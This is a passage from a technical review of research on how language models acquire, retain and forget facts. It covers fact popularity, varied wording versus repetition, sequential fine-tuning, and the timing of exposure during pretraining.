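At the start, the margin shrinks by about 1.90η per step for the famous fact and 1.38η for the obscure one. The famous fact has 2.3 times the margin but loses it about 1.4 times as fast, because the gradient is largest where the prediction is furthest from the target. At these starting rates, the famous fact would need only about 1.65 times as many steps to flip, though both rates fall as the old answer becomes less probable. Brief training can therefore flip even a famous fact on the trained prompt.

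But training adjusts weights, and the effect carries over only partly to other phrasings. Suppose every phrasing starts with the same margin M, and a share k of the reduction on the trained prompt carries over to an untrained one. If training stops when the new answer leads by 1 on the trained prompt, that prompt's margin has fallen by M + 1. The margin left on the untrained phrasing is:

M − k(M + 1)

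With k = 0.8, the old answer's lead on the untrained phrasing is 6.8 − 6.24 = 0.56 for the famous fact, so the old answer still wins. For the obscure fact it is 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, so the new answer wins. For the new answer to win on that phrasing, k must exceed M / (M + 1), which is 0.87 for the famous fact and 0.75 for the obscure one.

Assuming that every phrasing starts with the same margin probably understates how hard it is to replace a famous fact. Pretraining has usually presented a famous fact in many phrasings, so its answer is likely to lead by a wide margin on most of them, while an obscure fact's answer may lead on only a few. Any phrasing that the new training doesn't reach can still produce the old answer.

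Ordinary fine-tuning does leave this kind of gap between trained and untrained wording. When Ma and colleagues trained one layer of Llama 2 for 25 steps on each replacement fact, the model gave the new answer on 100% of the trained prompts and 70.5% of rewordings. They didn't break this result down by popularity.

#### A controlled test with unlearning

An experiment on unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing a fact, comes closer to isolating the effect of frequency. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the others. After training and before unlearning, the models answered about 80% of held-out questions correctly for both the frequent and the infrequent groups.

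The researchers then reversed the usual training objective on questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer, to make the correct answers less probable. Accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups at a similar pace. The researchers also asked the model to complete biographical sentences, which the unlearning had not used, and there it retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy for people who appeared more often in training. This matches the margin argument, which predicts similar results on the trained wording but more of the old answer left elsewhere for facts with more exposure.

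The pattern held for models with 20 million to 210 million weights and for a second unlearning method, but not when the researchers trained the model to answer "I don't know". In that case, biography completion stayed at 98% or above for both groups, presumably because the model had learned a stock reply to questions without losing many of either group's facts.

However, the frequent people also appeared in more varied wording, because the researchers drew new sentence templates to create the extra biographies. The experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from that of varied wording. It also removed an answer without replacing it, and replacing it might give different results.

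Krishnan and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for real facts in OLMo-7B. They counted how often a fact's subject and answer appeared within 200 tokens of each other in the pretraining data. In their frequent group, the two appeared together at least 100 times as often as in their infrequent group. The model lost facts about capital cities faster when they were in the infrequent group, both when it had to name the capital and when it had to judge a statement as true or false. Real capitals differ in many ways besides frequency, so the invented biographies are better evidence of whether frequency causes the difference.

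### Surviving training on other facts

The margin also shows why entrenchment and retention can differ. Training on a rival answer reduces the old answer's margin at every step. Training on other facts changes that margin only as a side effect, because the loss doesn't include the old answer. The margin can rise or fall, by an amount that depends on how much the old fact has in common with the new material.

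If later training disturbs every fact equally, answers with larger margins should be harder to overwrite, as in the earlier comparison of the Space Needle and Zorvathine. Suppose the training shifts each margin by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. An answer with a margin of 6.8 would then lose its lead about 1% of the time, and one with a margin of 3.0 about 16% of the time. Two recent studies make this picture less certain.

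Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tracked individual facts through 20 passes of LoRA fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B. The facts were the code numbers that two biomedical catalogues assign to their terms. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, for example, ataxia is HP:0001251. Before training, the researchers sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge if at least one was correct. They then used survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event occurs.

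Latent knowledge made learning faster. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn a code it had latent knowledge of, compared with 11.4 for the others. Averaged over training, it learned such facts at 2.72 times the rate of comparable facts without latent knowledge (the hazard ratio). It also learned faster when the code was common in the biomedical literature, but the frequency of the term alone made no detectable difference. This resembles the *LMEnt* result, in which counts of subject and answer together predicted recall better than counts of the subject alone.

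The test of forgetting used the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of terms for what genes do. Of the 43 sampled codes the model knew before training, it got 24 wrong at least once during the 20 passes. Latent knowledge did not detectably protect codes from being forgotten (hazard ratio 0.86). Continued exposure did protect them, as the model forgot codes in the training set at about a tenth of the rate of those left out.

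The result on latent knowledge is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 4.65, which is compatible with both strong protection and serious harm. All 43 answers were already the model's first choice, and a model that gives a correct answer even a 10% probability will produce it at least once in 50 samples 99.5% of the time. If the researchers used their yes-or-no definition, nearly all 43 facts would therefore have counted as having latent knowledge, leaving few others to compare them with. Codes that were more common in the literature seemed to last longer, with a hazard ratio of 0.33, but the interval of 0.10 to 1.16 just includes no effect. The study therefore provides good evidence that continued exposure protects facts, but little evidence about whether prior strength does.

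In the other, much larger study, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph of about 433,000 facts from Wikipedia, connecting facts that share an entity. They used LoRA to teach four Qwen and Gemma models false replacement facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, with 150 question-answer pairs for each. They then retested the models on facts up to five links away that they had previously gotten right. All four models were more likely to start getting a fact wrong if its answer was popular than if it was rare, even when the updated fact was rare.

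Across about 139,000 pairs of an updated fact and a nearby one, roughly 36% of the nearby facts became wrong. Confusion between similar names explains little of this, because about 90% of the pairs had quite dissimilar names, and the error rate among those pairs was still around 35%.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Ma and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues write that popular facts are also easier to change by a direct update, but their comparison under that heading counts errors in facts near the updated one, so it measures collateral loss. Their analysis of the models' attention also suggests that updates involving highly connected entities disturb the model's processing of neighbouring facts more. Popular facts could have larger margins and still be lost more often if updates also disturb them more.

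The measure of popularity may also matter. Zhang and colleagues measured it by the answer's in-degree, so an obscure footballer's birthplace counts as popular if he was born in London. A model might get that right mainly because London is a common answer, and such a guess would have a small margin. To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare facts that start from the same margin but differ in how popular their answers are.

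### Learning new facts about familiar entities

Popularity also affects how well a model learns the new information. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, models trained on revised Wikipedia pages about 50 frequently mentioned people and places and 50 less frequently mentioned ones, then answered ten questions about each. They barely learned the less frequent ones, and the paper reports that frequency in the original corpus was the strongest predictor of learning. Even the less frequent ones appeared in at least 1,000 documents, so the comparison doesn't cover truly obscure entities.

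The average scores give a different impression. These are the scores before training and at each model's best checkpoint:

| Model | Frequent entities | Less frequent entities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 7B | 49% → 56% | 33% → 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 63% | 44% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% → 50% | 22% → 33% |

The two groups gained almost the same amount. The paper counts an entity as acquired when the model reaches 60% on its ten questions, and frequent entities started much closer to that threshold. The same improvement could therefore push many frequent entities past it and leave most of the others below. Frequency clearly predicts which entities cross the threshold, but these averages don't show that the models learned more about the frequent ones. The questions about less frequent entities weren't much harder in themselves, because the two groups scored within four points of each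 other in every model when the researchers put the relevant document in the prompt.

Many of the questions probably concerned facts that the revision had left unchanged, so the scores mix learning new facts, refreshing known ones and overwriting old ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi offer cleaner evidence that prior knowledge speeds up learning, but their model already had latent knowledge of the correct answer it was being taught. When the new answer contradicts the old one, familiarity with the subject could make the new statement easier to learn, while the old answer's larger margin makes the old answer harder to replace.

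Whether a fact is overwritten also depends on how often its replacement appears in the new text. In *DocTER* (2023), which tests edits drawn from documents, most editing methods worked better when the documents mentioned the new fact more often. A popular fact may persist after one contradicting sentence but not after hundreds. To measure the effect of popularity alone, an experiment would have to fix the number and wording of the new mentions and vary only how often the old answer appeared in pretraining.

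## Does varied wording make a new fact last longer than repetition does?

Varied wording makes a new fact easier for a model to use, but there is little evidence that it protects that fact from later training. When researchers tested the effects of varying earlier and later facts separately, an earlier fact survived much better if the model learned the later facts from varied examples. Varying the earlier fact itself made no clear difference. The question matters here because a pretraining corpus usually states a well-known fact in many ways, while a fine-tuning set may repeat a single sentence.

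### Synthetic biographies

The claim that rewording matters comes largely from an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which used generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each sentence had about 50 possible templates.

The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, whose answers it could only have learned from the biographies.

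| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in the standard order | 41% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model memorized the text almost perfectly but could answer few questions about it. Over half of the few points it scored came from birth dates, which always followed the name directly. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the same biographies, also failed on the questions.

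Allen-Zhu and Li kept the number of training steps constant. By a rough calculation, each person's details appeared 540 times in every condition, either as one text seen 540 times or as five texts seen about 108 times each. The improvement therefore came from variety, not extra exposure. But shuffling the same sentences helped more than rewording them in a fixed order, so varied wording explains only part of the improvement.

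Sentence order matters because if the employer always comes after the birth date, university and major, the model can predict it from that whole stretch of text without linking it to the person's name. A question that gives only the name then lacks the cues the model relied on. When the order varies, the name is the only cue that reliably comes before the employer.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activity. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, a probe identified the employer just 2% of the time until right before the employer's name appeared. When it had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could read nearly all six details before the text had stated any of them. The accuracy of another probe, which used only the person's name, closely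 tracked the model's accuracy on questions.

Varied wording also made the model more accurate about people whose own biographies didn't vary. The researchers added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. It seems that the varied biographies taught the model to attach details to names, including the names of people with only one biography.

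Including questions in the original training also made the knowledge usable. A model trained on all the biographies and on questions about half the people correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

These experiments used very small models and artificial text. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a version of the same dataset and cites earlier work in which small models trained on that dataset stored and used knowledge much as large models do. The more important limit is that Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model could extract a fact, but not whether it could still do so after learning many others.

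### A one-layer theory

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, derived a similar result mathematically. They analysed a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each pretraining example contains a subject, a relation phrase such as "was born in" or "hails from", and an answer. Frequent facts appear with K different phrases and rare facts with only one.

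The fine-tuning questions contain the subject and a question-format marker, but no relation phrase. The model has learned to produce the answer from the subject and a phrase together, so at first it can't retrieve the stored fact from the question. Fine-tuning teaches it to respond to the marker as it would to the phrases. Training on a question about a fact learned through K phrases links the marker to roughly K of them. Once the marker is linked to enough phrases, the model can also answer questions about facts that fine-tuning never mentioned.

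If n is the number of fine-tuning questions and R is the number of possible phrases for the relation, the error on the remaining facts satisfies:

error ≤ R · exp(−nK² / 2R²)

Suppose there are 50 possible phrases and 1,000 fine-tuning questions. With five phrases per fact, the bound on the error is about 34%, and with six it is about 4%. With one phrase, the bound is far above 100%, so it is uninformative. A model trained on only one phrase per fact would need 25,000 questions to match the bound for five phrases.

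This probably overstates the value of extra phrases. The squared terms have the form of a standard inequality that limits how far a count can fall below its average, and such inequalities are often loose. The chance that fine-tuning misses a given phrase is closer to exp(−nK/R), so doubling K lowers it only as much as doubling n does. Xu and Chen's condition for failure also depends on nK/R. When that ratio is too small, the model may store a fact but be unable to give it as an answer.

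The theory offers an explanation for the celebrity effect, because fine-tuning on questions about facts worded many ways can help the model answer questions about facts worded only one way. Xu and Chen also trained GPT-2 on films and their directors, and its accuracy on directors left out of fine-tuning rose with the number of phrases and questions. But the proof assumes that the internal vectors for different words don't overlap, and it fixes one of the model's weight matrices in advance. It also doesn't cover what happens after fine-tuning, so it doesn't predict how long the facts last.

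### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues did test retention in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, using invented facts like the one about Zorvathine. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. They taught it each fact either by repeating the bare statement with trivial changes to the framing or by using 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, worked implications and contrasts with the familiar belief that the fact contradicts.

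Repetition was better for teaching the model to recite a fact. After 24 training steps on the repeated statement, the model correctly answered 97% of recall questions and 95% of paraphrased ones, compared with 88% and 83% after 96 steps on varied examples. But the model used the fact better when it trained on varied examples. At 96 steps, it scored 21 percentage points higher with them than with repetition on application questions, 18 points higher on questions that combined the fact with other knowledge, and 29 points higher on questions that set the fact against the familiar belief.

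The varied examples contained more than new wording, so this comparison can't show that wording caused the improvement. A smaller experiment on 32 facts comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. After training on the repeated statement, lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by 27.4 points, meaning that the model often stated the fact without drawing the conclusion. Training on 24 differently worded recall and paraphrase prompts reduced the difference to 5.4 points, although none of the prompts contained a conclusion. Varied prompts were therefore enough to make the facts usable, and training on examples that did apply the facts gave a score 8.7 points lower.

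Facts taught this way were still much harder to use than facts in a prompt. O'Neill and colleagues wrote 47 questions that each required two of the taught facts. The model answered 32% of them when it had learned both facts through training, and 91% when both were in the prompt. When asked simply to state a fact it had learned from varied examples, the model succeeded only 34% of the time.

To test retention, they taught the model twenty facts one after another, with 192 training steps for each. They merged each LoRA addition into the weights before starting the next fact, then retested the earlier facts at the end. Accuracy was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. The repeated statements had worked at first, with the model answering 65% of questions about those facts correctly before it learned any others. On a second set of facts, final accuracy was 1% to 7% with repeated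 statements and 31% to 49% with varied examples.

Varied examples slowed forgetting but did not stop it. In a run of one hundred facts, accuracy on the earlier ones levelled off at 25% to 28%.

Varied examples may make a fact durable, but these results don't establish that, because every fact in a sequence received the same kind of training. The model that learned its first fact from varied examples also learned the next nineteen that way, so the difference could come from how it learned the first fact, the later ones or both.

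### Whose wording matters?

The researchers varied the training for the earlier and later facts independently to separate these possibilities. They used 24 new facts as the earlier ones, followed each with ten others, and ran everything three times. They counted only questions the model answered correctly right after learning the fact under both methods, so both versions of the fact started equal.

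| Training for the earlier fact | Retained after ten repeated-statement facts | Retained after ten varied-example facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the earlier fact by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the earlier fact itself changed its retention by −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). If variety protects the fact it describes, the benefit in this experiment was probably no more than about 4 points.

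For questions the model could answer after both kinds of training, varied wording didn't make that ability last noticeably longer. This comparison excludes questions the model could answer only after varied training, so variety may well still leave more knowledge in total, because the model can do more with the fact to begin with.

Chang and colleagues found that, during pretraining, models in most cases forgot paraphrased passages more slowly than passages repeated word for word, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But they measured log-probability rather than correct answers, and the later training used ordinary pretraining text.

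An earlier, smaller version of the crossed experiment trained a model on five facts and then on fifteen more. Retention of the first five fell by 37.0 points when the later facts were taught as repeated statements and by 6.7 points when they were taught as varied examples. It barely changed (−1.9 and +2.4 points) when they were taught by two forms of context distillation, which trains a model to match the probabilities the original model gives when the fact is in its prompt. These figures are rough because they cover only five facts, and distillation did less well in the twenty-fact sequence, retaining 14% to 32%. Still, the results suggest that variety isn't the only way to make later training less destructive.

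Rehearsal, also called replay, is another method that changes the later training and leaves the original training unchanged. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a system for teaching a model successive batches of material. Including earlier material in each update raised retention of the first batch after five later updates from 19.3% to 84.8%.

### General damage from repeated statements

Part of the 37.6-point difference may reflect damage to the whole model, since a badly damaged model will fail questions about old facts even if it still holds them. The original model passed about 80% of a set of general tests. After training on repeated statements of twenty facts in sequence, it passed only 3% to 37%. By then, even with the forgotten facts in its prompt, it correctly answered only 14% of questions about them, compared with 77% to 80% after training on varied examples.

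O'Neill and colleagues tried to rule out the crudest form of this problem, in which the model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. They removed every question that had produced such an answer in any condition, and the effect of the later facts was still 36.8 points. They also cut the repeated training from 192 steps per fact to 24. The general score then fell from 80% to 54%, and the model retained only 6% of the earlier facts. So the poor retention doesn't depend on extreme damage, although the drop in the general score is still large.

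Update size is harder to rule out, because the researchers matched the number of training steps but not the size of the weight changes. Repeated statements may have changed the weights more, for example if identical text keeps moving the weights in similar directions while updates from varied texts partly cancel out.

One of their own experiments suggests that this matters. They added a penalty for shifting the model's output probabilities away from what they had been just before each new fact. Without the penalty, repeated statements cost the model 66 points on the general tests and left 1% retention. With the strongest penalty, the loss was 5 points and retention was 36%. The model also learned the facts less well, answering 49% of questions right after training, but it kept most of what it learned. Repetition therefore doesn't have to destroy earlier facts if something restrains each update.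 (The penalty did not bring the model's outputs measurably closer to the original model's, so the total distance it moved can't be the whole explanation.)

A better test would match the size of the weight changes and use later examples that differ only in wording. The varied examples in the crossed experiment also included questions and worked implications, and any of these differences could have made the later training less disruptive. The smaller experiment that isolated varied prompts measured only how well the model used a fact right after learning it.

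A further limitation is that most of the facts contradict something familiar, as Zorvathine does, while many facts that people want to teach a model contradict nothing. The researchers therefore also compared neutral facts with contradictory ones. The neutral facts did worse, by 12.3 points, under both kinds of training, although the researchers had expected the contradictory ones to fade faster. This result rests on 19 matched comparisons whose questions may have differed in difficulty, and it was not statistically significant under a simpler test. But varied examples had a large lead on this set too, so their advantage doesn't seem to depend on a clash with familiar beliefs.

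### What the model keeps of a forgotten fact

After the twentieth lesson, the model failed every question about some of the facts it had been taught by repetition, but those facts still kept a median 69% of their log-probability gain. Statements the researchers had never taught also became more probable during the sequence, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 57%. Among facts taught with varied examples, only three failed every question, and their corrected figure was 67%.

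Of 327 incorrect answers about facts taught by repetition, 225 (68.8%) included content from something the model had learned afterwards. For example, the model might say that the metal Zorvathine has a property that came from a later lesson. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the model still stores the old fact but loses access to it, because later training redirects old questions to new content.

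These wrong answers may have a more general explanation, since heavy repetition can evidently teach a model to produce the latest sentence whatever the question is. In another of their tests, a model that had learned one unrelated fact by repetition recited that statement in reply to every question and scored zero. If the same thing happened here, the later facts in the wrong answers aren't evidence that each one had displaced a particular earlier fact. After varied examples, only 1% of wrong answers contained a later fact, but these answers too concerned just three facts.

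An attempt to reteach a forgotten fact gives some support to the idea of blocked access. After the varied-example sequence, one forgotten fact used all the training steps allowed, while a new fact needed only eight. If the old fact had merely weakened, relearning it should have been faster than learning a new one. But there were so few forgotten facts to test that the difference could come from the particular facts chosen.

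## Does it matter when in training a fact is first seen?

Timing seems to matter, but training on a fact early is not enough to make it last. In one experiment, a model trained on certain texts only in the first quarter of pretraining had forgotten them by the end. In another, models trained on a subject both during and after pretraining retained more of it through later fine-tuning than models trained on it only after pretraining. Neither experiment tracked individual facts through fine-tuning, so applying these results to facts is partly inference.

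### Early exposure followed by more training

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained small models in three stages. They pretrained the models on C4, a large collection of web text, then trained each one on a narrower collection, such as writing about music, in a stage they call post-training. Finally, they fine-tuned it on a different collection, such as writing about chemistry, and measured how well it still predicted writing about music.

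The main models had 135 million weights and saw about 10 billion tokens in pretraining. The researchers mixed 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the music collection into the pretraining data. The collection held 30, 150 or 300 million tokens, so it made up at most about 3% of the pretraining text. Post-training continued until a model stopped improving on music it had not seen. The chemistry stage then lasted 200 million tokens.

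Straight after post-training, the models predicted music about equally well, however much of it they had seen in pretraining. A difference appeared only after the chemistry stage, when the models that had seen more music in pretraining predicted it better.

These models had also seen more music in total. To remove that advantage, the researchers gave every model one pass through the collection and varied only how it was split between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage.

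The researchers conclude that the best division lies between the two extremes, which makes sense for a developer who cares about performance at both points. But they also report that the final loss on music kept falling as the early share rose, which would favour putting everything in pretraining if only retention mattered. Either way, some early exposure was better than none.

Moving the music also changed more than its timing. In pretraining, the music was mixed with web pages, while in post-training the model trained on music alone. The learning-rate schedules differed too. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models benefited from training on the music sooner or from having it mixed with other text. "Early" here means before post-training, not near the start of pretraining.

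The researchers repeated the comparison under many training settings and compared the best trade-offs between keeping the old subject and learning the new one. In models with 135 million weights, early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of subjects tested. It also helped with LoRA post-training, although full training generally gave a better trade-off.

Early exposure also helped models with 1 billion weights when the post-training material was music or a modern mixture of instructions and answers. With FLAN, an older instruction collection, it made no noticeable difference to how much the larger models kept for a given amount of new learning.

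#### From a subject to a single fact

The researchers measured all these losses on text they held back from training. A model could do well on unseen music text by learning musical vocabulary and typical phrasing, without remembering any particular statement from the collection.

A check on OLMo 2 7B comes a little closer to testing single facts, because the researchers scored individual examples. They took a public instruction-tuned version of the model, fine-tuned it further on 52 million tokens of chemistry, and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 of the instruction-tuning examples. The loss rose less on examples that were already predictable to the model before any fine-tuning. Among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well, the loss rose only about a quarter as much on these familiar examples as on unfamiliar ones.

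This may have a simpler explanation than protection by early learning. Suppose instruction tuning lowers the loss on one example from 1.2 to 1.0 and on another from 3.0 to 1.0. If chemistry training then undoes the same share of both improvements, the second loss will rise ten times as much as the first. The result fits the idea that models mostly lose what fine-tuning added, but it doesn't show that pretraining made those additions more durable.

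### The linear model

To explain the benefit, the researchers adapted a simplified network from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. It has two layers and does nothing except multiply an input x by two matrices:

prediction = W₁W₂x

Each training stage has its own ideal matrix. The ideal matrices share the same directions and differ only in the strength they assign to each one. These strengths (the singular values) are the model's "features", and they come in three kinds:

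- Invariant features should have the same strength in every stage.
- Inconsistent features should be stronger in post-training than in pretraining or later fine-tuning.
- Specialised features matter only for the post-training data, because inputs in the other stages never vary in those directions.

Such a network learns its strongest features first. It also can't learn a feature whose strength is exactly zero, because the update to each layer is multiplied by the other layer's weight.

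Without early exposure, the specialised features stay at zero throughout training. Post-training can adjust only the inconsistent features, and later fine-tuning moves those back. Early exposure can give the specialised features some strength during pretraining. Post-training then increases that strength, and later fine-tuning does not change it because the fine-tuning data never activate those features.

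For example, suppose one inconsistent feature should have a strength of 3 in post-training and 1 in the other stages, and one specialised feature should have a strength of 4. The loss on the post-training task is the sum of the squared errors in the two strengths.

| Features learned in pretraining | Loss after post-training | Loss after later fine-tuning | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inconsistent only (no early exposure) | 0 + 16 = 16 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 4 |
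| Specialised only (early exposure) | 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0 |
| Both (early exposure, longer pretraining) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 |

The paper's proof covers the case in the middle row, where pretraining stops before the network has learned the inconsistent feature. If pretraining continues until the network has learned both features, it forgets as much as it would without early exposure, but still ends with a much lower loss. In both cases, the network with early exposure also does better right after post-training. The real models did about equally well at that point with or without early exposure, so the linear model doesn't reproduce the most surprising part of the experiment.

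The middle row also requires the specialised feature to be strong enough for the network to learn it before the inconsistent one. If α is the share of post-training data in pretraining and β is the specialised feature's ideal strength, the condition is:

αβ > (1 − α)σ_pre + ασ_post

Here σ_pre and σ_post are the inconsistent feature's ideal strengths in pretraining and post-training. With the numbers above, the post-training data would have to make up more than half of the pretraining text. If it made up 3%, β would have to exceed 35.

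As written, the proof also assumes that β is less than half the difference between σ_post and σ_pre. That contradicts the condition, because αβ would then be less than half of ασ_post. The conclusion seems to hold without this assumption if post-training runs for long enough. The linear model illustrates how later training could miss some knowledge, but it is not strong evidence that language models work this way, because real networks are nonlinear and may be able to build new features during post-training.

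### Early exposure with nothing afterwards

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models remember particular texts. The researchers inserted book passages, Wikipedia passages, invented biographies, chats and benchmark questions into the pretraining data of otherwise ordinary models. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. Together, the insertions made up 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

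Six models were trained to test the effect of timing. Each had 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens in 48,000 updates. Two received the insertions only in the first or the second half of pretraining, and the other four received them in a single quarter.

Wei and colleagues found no memorization at the end of training in the model that saw the texts only in the first quarter. The model that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw the same number of copies spread over the whole run. They describe their tests as giving a lower bound on memorization, so the first model may still have retained a little of the texts.

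They also tested the four single-quarter models every 2,000 updates, using texts that appeared 256 times. For Wikipedia passages, they measured the average log-probability of each token. For news sentences, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the version it had seen than to an unseen paraphrase. Both measures rose while the model was seeing the copies, peaked once it had seen them all, and then declined. Even 256 copies in one stretch of pretraining therefore didn't prevent forgetting.

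The first-quarter model trained for another 36,000 updates after its last possible exposure, longer than the 25,000 after which Chang and colleagues expected the gain from identical copies to disappear. The batches in Hubble were about half as large, so the comparison is rough, but the results agree.

The learning rate also differed between quarters. It peaked at 0.0004 early in the run, had fallen to about 0.0001 by the start of the last quarter, and ended at 0.00004. Texts seen late therefore produced smaller updates, but fewer and smaller updates followed them. In the OLMo 2 rerun, where the learning rate fell to zero, these effects roughly cancelled out, and early and late documents ended with similar traces. The effects did not cancel out in Hubble, perhaps because the run was longer and its learning rate never fell below a tenth of its peak.

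Other Hubble models had 8 billion weights and trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. When both corpora contained the same number of copies of a text, the model trained on 500 billion tokens remembered it less well on nearly every test. In the larger corpus, the copies were further apart and more unrelated text followed them, so this result also fits the idea that memory of a fact builds up only when exposures are close enough together. Larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones to remember a text equally well.

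### Do the two findings conflict?

Hubble and the early-exposure study tested different things, so their results don't conflict, even though early exposure looks useless in the first and valuable in the second. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues tested whether a model remembers a text through the rest of pretraining without seeing it again. The other researchers tested whether a model that has met a subject at two different points keeps its knowledge of that subject through a short stage of fine-tuning. The first-quarter Hubble model trained on at least 75 billion tokens after the insertions, while the chemistry fine-tuning in the other study lasted 200 million.

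Both results could be true if early exposure changes how a model represents some material and later training on that material builds on the change. The early memory could then fade without further training but still make later learning more durable. The linear model describes one way this might happen.

The one-pass experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation. In its most extreme condition, the models saw all the music during pretraining, then moved to chemistry with no post-training in between. The researchers describe these models as retaining the most music knowledge, so early exposure helped even without further training on music.

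The shorter period of forgetting probably accounts for much of the difference between the studies. The difference in what they measured may also matter. A model can keep learning about music throughout pretraining because ordinary web pages mention it, but those pages never give the birthplace of a person whom Wei and colleagues invented.

Together, the two results suggest that if Zorvathine appeared only near the start of pretraining, the model would probably be unable to recall its melting behaviour by the end. If texts about Zorvathine appeared throughout pretraining and the model was then trained on the fact again in fine-tuning, that fact might outlast one learned only in fine-tuning, though neither study tested this second case.

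### Does long pretraining make a model more fragile?

Timing could also matter because the model changes over time. By the time fine-tuning starts, it has already trained on billions or trillions of tokens, and it may learn or forget facts differently than it did earlier.

Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Longer pretraining always improved the model before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3 percentage points lower on a test of instruction following and about 2 points lower on several reasoning and question-answering tests. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

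The OLMo versions came from a single run, so they differed in learning rate as well as amount of training. The researchers therefore trained separate models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero for each. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise harmed its predictions on ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern.

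A lower learning rate can reduce the damage, but it can also prevent the model from learning the new task well. Even with the best rate chosen for each new task, very long pretraining led to worse predictions on web text in four of six tasks. In two of the six, it also made the model worse at the new task.

Their theory uses the linear network described above. If noise of size γ disturbs the weights of a network with d dimensions, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the loss by at least:

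(2dγ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2dγ² equals 1. For a feature of strength 3, this lower limit is −6, so learning the feature can reduce the loss considerably. For a feature of strength 0.5, the loss must rise by at least 0.25. The network learns its weakest features last, so longer pretraining eventually adds features that increase the loss under noise more than they reduce it.

Springer and colleagues measured benchmark scores and general prediction, not facts, so their work doesn't show whether obscure facts are weak features that a model learns late and loses easily. Their clearest result is that a heavily pretrained model loses more of its general ability for a given amount of disturbance. That makes pretrained knowledge more vulnerable to fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain why a fine-tuned fact would be weaker than a pretrained one.

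*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that bears more directly on new facts. It measures knowledge entropy, which is high when a model draws on many of the memory sources in its weights and low when it relies heavily on a few. With the usual entropy formula, eight equally active sources would give a value of about 2.1. If one source supplied 93% of the activity and the other seven supplied 1% each, the value would be about 0.4.

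Knowledge entropy fell steadily over pretraining, and models with lower entropy were worse at acquiring and retaining new knowledge. Many other things change during pretraining, so this correlation doesn't establish that low entropy causes the problem. But when Kim and colleagues made inactive memory sources more active, the models learned and retained more, which is some evidence that it does.

Chang and colleagues' measurements support only half of this. At a constant learning rate, their most trained checkpoint forgot somewhat faster than earlier ones, but it was no worse at learning.

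*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models absorbed text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they had more unused capacity before that. It also cites evidence that later checkpoints memorise new sequences more easily, including sequences unlike the rest of the training data. Differences in learning rate and in how each study measures learning could explain some of the disagreement. So far, the evidence that long pretraining makes a model easier to disturb is stronger than the evidence that it makes new facts harder to learn.

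## Under the same later training, do late-learned facts fade faster?

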